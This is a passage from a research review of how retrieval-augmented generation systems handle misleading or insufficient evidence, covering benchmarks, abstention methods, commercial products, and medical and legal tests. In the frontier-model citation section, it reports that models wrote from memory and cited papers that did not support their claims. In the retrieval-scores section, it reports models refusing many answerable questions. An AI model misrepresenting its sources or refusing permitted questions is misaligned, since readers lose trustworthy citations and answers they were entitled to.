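| GRACE | Judgment of the evidence comes first | Answer, gold passages and key sentences |
| CTRL-RAG | No reward for a wrong answer | Answer and supporting documents |
| Jia and colleagues | Penalty for answers that resemble false ones | Answer, plus a separate set of true and false answers |

Several groups reduce the cost of labels by generating them. For GEAR and LongRLVR, a language model writes questions from chosen parts of a document, so the location of the evidence is already known. But these labels record only where the evidence is, and its truth is assumed.

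Counterfactual passages remain a problem, such as the one naming Vajpayee as India's prime minister in 2012. If the training data labels that passage as supporting evidence, CTRL-RAG's likelihood reward favours "Vajpayee". Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise a correct answer that contradicts a wrong document. Multiplying the reward by correctness reduces it to zero for "Vajpayee". But "Manmohan Singh" also gets zero because the passage makes that answer less likely, so the model learns nothing from the example.

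DyKnow-RAG can learn from such a case because it needs no label for the passage. If the model often answers "Manmohan Singh" without the passage and "Vajpayee" with it, training makes "Manmohan Singh" more likely even when the passage is present. If the model never produces the right answer with or without the passage, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

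## Complete systems with ordinary retrieval errors

Several studies ran complete systems on unaltered search results and scored the answers. Tests with planted passages can show that a model is easy to mislead, but these studies were designed to measure how often that happens when an ordinary retriever chooses the passages.

### Average gains and individual losses

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 passages from Wikipedia. They used a keyword retriever and a dense one, and put the passages in three different orders. They defined three measures:

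- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share in which an answer is at least as good as the answers with fewer passages.
- Retrieval order robustness is 1 − 2σ, averaged over questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across the three orders.

Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Retrieval raised average accuracy for most models, and adding more passages usually raised it further. These results are much better than those with planted passages, but an average gain can hide many questions that a model answers correctly only without retrieval.

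| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but ten correct answers become wrong. If the system could always keep the better of its two answers, it would reach 78%.

The no-degradation rate in this example is 90%, even though the model lost one in six of its correct answers. The measure also favours weak models, because an answer that is already wrong can't get worse. If a model answers only 30 questions correctly without retrieval and loses 5 of those answers with it, it scores 95%, although it also loses one in six. This probably explains why some larger models scored lower than smaller ones, and Cao and colleagues give much the same reason.

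Mistral Large did worse with retrieval than without it on about 14% of the questions. It beat o3-mini when neither model had passages but lost to it when both did. Some of the 14% may be noise, because a lucky guess without retrieval followed by a wrong answer with it counts as harm from retrieval. The Llama model that judged the answers also agreed with GPT-4o on only 93% of a sample.

Showing a model its own earlier answer together with the passages made the model more robust but limited how much it could gain from retrieval. Asking it to pick out the relevant passages first did not help. Most models did slightly better with the highest-ranked passages last, next to the question. This fits the idea that the first passage in *MisleadQA* had an advantage because it was closest to the question.

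### Whether the retrieved text can support an answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, let the models decline to answer, which Cao and colleagues did not, and sorted the cases by whether the retrieved text could support an answer. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for some plausible answer to the question. The sentence about Jason Gerhardt playing Cooper Barrett is not sufficient for the question about the character Jason, but a false sentence saying that Gerhardt plays Jason would be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A system can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer, but the test cannot detect a false passage.

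The automatic rater is Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and one worked example. Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. A check for whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels on 81%, and it requires having the answer in advance.

The next table shows how often models gave a wrong answer or declined on those 115 cases, in percent, using the human labels.

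| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

With only 63 cases where the context was sufficient and 52 where it was not, one answer changes a percentage by almost two points. On larger datasets, where the rater supplied the labels, models given insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined to answer, especially if the question needed several facts.

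These models are from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has found similar problems but does not provide updated rates. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu that has five levels of sufficiency instead of two. Models tested on it still answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on the categories for missing and conflicting evidence.

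Declining to answer whenever the rater rates the context insufficient would prevent some wrong answers but also discard many right ones. GPT-4o answered about 60% of such questions correctly on two of the datasets. Sometimes it could answer without the context, and sometimes the context supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest. A guess on a yes-or-no question also has an even chance of being right.

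Joren and colleagues therefore combine the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate that its answer is right. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to earlier answers, turns the two into a score, and the system declines if the score is below a threshold. As an invented example, let the estimated probability of a right answer be

σ(−3 + 4 × confidence + sufficiency)

where σ is the logistic function and sufficiency is 1 or 0. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets 0.77 if the context is sufficient and 0.55 if it is not. With a threshold of 0.65, the system gives the first answer and withholds the second. It would still give an answer from memory with a confidence of 0.95 and insufficient context, because that scores 0.69.

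Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, adding the sufficiency verdict raised accuracy on those answers by more than 5 percentage points over using confidence alone. The verdict made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, where its fitted weight was zero.

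Joren and colleagues also tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to abstain by fine-tuning it. They chose a fifth of the training examples, all with insufficient context, and replaced the target answer with "I don't know". After training, the model declined to answer 2.2% of the time on MuSiQue, down from 11.8%, and gave more wrong answers. The reinforcement learning methods that reward a model for saying its evidence is insufficient may therefore work better.

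### A test of commercial products

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial retrieval products on 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They disclosed this and released their records. Their product did not come first on their main score.

They uploaded the same 1,000 documents to each product. They later found that 18 questions had no answer in the collection, but kept them to see whether the products would decline to answer. The table gives percentages, with "Wrong" calculated by subtracting right answers and refusals from the total.

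| System | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answered when the documents had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini | 96.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 98.1 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6 | 16.0 | 55.4 | not applicable |

Retrieval cut wrong answers from more than half to 2% or 3%. This is strong evidence that retrieval can help far more than it harms, but the conditions were favourable. Do Rosario and colleagues built the collection by finding one document for each question, so 982 questions had a page with the answer, and there were probably few similar pages that could be retrieved by mistake. A company archive with ten versions of the same policy would be a harder test. The model could also answer few of the questions without retrieval, so there were few correct answers for misleading passages to override.

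The products differed most on the 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents. Gemini answered them in 53 of 54 attempts and was right in 33. Whether answering such questions is a fault depends on how the product is used, as with the instructions to answer only from the context. The comparison is also uneven, because the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents did not help, and CustomGPT.ai was not.

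Excluding those 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, wrong answers mostly arise when retrieval returns text that does not settle the question and the model answers anyway. That is plausible, but a citation shows only that the search returned something. They report the same pattern for Gemini, at 100%, but that figure is uninformative because Gemini attached retrieved text to practically every answer, right or wrong.

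### Frontier models that neglect the passages they cite

Strong models can also answer well while making little use of the documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes an entry in a competition with 47 scientific questions, each accompanied by ten papers, some of them irrelevant. Michaels and Johnson gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the full text of all ten papers. For comparison, they gave selected extracts to Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, with and without corrective steps. These steps filter the extracts beforehand, as Corrective RAG does, and afterwards remove citations that don't support the text.

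An AI judge split each answer into claims and checked them against the papers. The last column uses the organisers' own list of relevant papers. All figures are percentages.

| System | Claims supported by a cited paper | Claims supported by any of the ten | Cited papers that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 4 with corrective steps | 75.8 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7 | 55.9 | 90.4 |
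| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.8 | 55.3 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude were much better at choosing the right papers, but nearly half of their claims had no support in any of the ten papers. About another 14% of GPT-5.5's claims had support only in a paper it did not cite. Both models' answers were still the closest to the reference answers. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two models mostly wrote from memory and then cited suitable papers. If so, a false-positive retrieval would do these models little harm, but a reader who checks a citation would often not find the claim there.

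The evidence is thin. The only judge was a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. The prompt asked for a synthesis, which encourages claims that go beyond the papers, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Closeness to the reference is also a rough measure. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026), by another team in the competition, attributes differences in one such score largely to wording. The corrective steps produced no statistically significant improvement in Gemma's citations.

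In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the numbers of the lines they used, so that no judge of citations was needed. In long texts with two relevant sentences, GPT-5 cited each of them more than 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the other only 21%. Models therefore differ a good deal in how often they neglect evidence.

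### Better retrieval scores and worse answers

Developers often tune a retriever by how often it finds a relevant passage. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports that this rate can rise while the answers get worse. The test used 500 questions, varied the number of retrieved chunks, and scored each answer by F1, which measures its word overlap with the reference.

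| Chunks retrieved | Found the right source | Answer in the prompt | F1 | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracts the generator, but truncation may be a simpler explanation. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old model, and the software cut prompts off at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so cutting the end of a long prompt would remove the question. The erratic results fit this explanation: with five chunks, F1 was 0.242 for chunks of 120 tokens but 0.524 for chunks of 140. Distraction alone is unlikely to produce such a difference, so the study is weak evidence about current models, which accept far longer prompts.

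Other results conflict on whether higher retrieval scores mean better answers. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) tested three models on two datasets and found that better retrieval did not guarantee better answers, and that answering strictly from the retrieved evidence often gave worse results than answering without retrieval. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that retrieval scores reliably predicted answer quality when they were based on how many of the needed facts the passages covered, although the link could weaken in systems that search repeatedly.

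Part of the disagreement may come from what the score counts. Banerjee and colleagues retrieved ten chunks for each news question, and each question needed two to four facts. The chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A retriever can therefore score highly for finding something relevant and still leave most questions without full evidence.

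They then compared answers from the ten chunks with answers from a long prompt that contained every needed article and 20 others. On 50 questions, GPT-5's accuracy was 60% with the chunks and 86% with the articles, and Sonnet 4.5's was 48% and 82%. Missing evidence probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the gap did not close even with 200 chunks, which made the prompt about as long as the one with the articles.

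The questions in a second test referred to research papers by an author's name or part of a title, and the same 11 papers were available either whole or as retrieved fragments. Five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all did better with the whole papers. They refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions with retrieved fragments, compared with 13% to 18% with the whole papers. The sample was only 38 questions, but the results suggest that recent models often decline to answer when retrieval fails, whereas the 2024 models more often guessed.

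### Medicine and law

The most detailed human evaluation is *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 medical experts checked the passages, citations and statements behind GPT-4o's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled those in the US medical licensing examination. Only 22% of the retrieved passages (16 per question) were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

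With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The table shows the percentage of statements that were true for each type of source the model cited.

| Source cited | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1 | 93.8 |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2 | 85.5 |
| Source the model supplied itself | 96.4 | 85.0 |

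Irrelevant passages seem to have displaced some of what Llama would otherwise have said. When the retrieved passages did not support a point that a complete answer needed, Llama included that point 44.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% without retrieval. Llama's accuracy was also 8 points lower when the passages were irrelevant, but this is weaker evidence that they did harm. Its statements were just as unreliable when it supplied its own source, so it may know less about the subjects for which retrieval fails.

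Kim and colleagues then filtered out irrelevant passages and searched again using the model's first answer as the query. They report that Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of examination questions, rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 62.0% with 32 ordinary passages and 64.8% with both additions. Most of the 12-point gain therefore came from ordinary retrieval.

Stronger models may need less of this help. In *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 out of 5 with exactly the right abstracts and 3.17 with ordinary retrieval. Gemma 27B, given the same number of retrieved abstracts per query, fell from 2.58 to 2.31. However, the irrelevant abstracts in the collection were random rather than near-misses.

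*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) tested commercial legal tools on surveys of US statutes. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, both below a standard RAG system. Errors across the systems included missed statutes and misread exceptions. These accuracy figures are far below those for the general products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested, which suggests that the difficulty of the collection and the questions matters a lot.

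### Search agents

A search agent writes its own queries, so a misleading result can also affect what it searches for next. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on questions that take many searches. When a candidate answer did not fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the question, while Claude often kept researching the same candidate. This comparison is drawn from cases in which GPT-5.5 did better, so it is weak evidence of how often either model makes the mistake.

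Accuracy also depends on the search software. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), switching from a common search system to each developer's own raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 42%. It is therefore hard to judge a search product's reliability from its model alone.

In *DRNOISE* (2026), one planted false document cut the accuracy of four strong agents by 66 to 88 points. Agents' low error rates with ordinary retrieval may partly reflect how rarely clean collections contain such a document.

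### Retrieval, reading and prior knowledge

When a complete system gives a wrong answer, the retriever may have missed the evidence or the generator may have misread it. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) classifies an answer as a hallucination if it contains facts that are not in the retrieved text. It classifies a wrong answer that keeps to the text as a retrieval error if no relevant passage was retrieved, and as a reasoning error if one was.

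The rule gives each error one label, but many errors have more than one cause. Suppose a system retrieves only the Gerhardt sentence and answers that Jason Gerhardt plays Jason. The rule labels this answer a hallucination because the sentence does not state it. But the retriever also failed, and a generator able to produce the right answer without retrieval could have ignored the sentence. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) also notes that an error can arise from the interaction between the retriever and the generator.

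Right answers are just as ambiguous. GPT-5 answered 60% of the news questions correctly when given ten chunks, although the chunks contained all the needed facts for only about 19%. Many of its right answers must have come from partial evidence, prior knowledge or guessing, and the score doesn't show which. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a large study that found small and inconsistent gains from retrieval in biomedicine, acknowledges the same problem.

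The model's citations don't establish whether a false positive caused a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues compared answers with and without retrieval, which at least shows whether the retrieved text changed the result. But they added or removed all the passages at once, so when retrieval turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the error can't be traced to a particular false positive.
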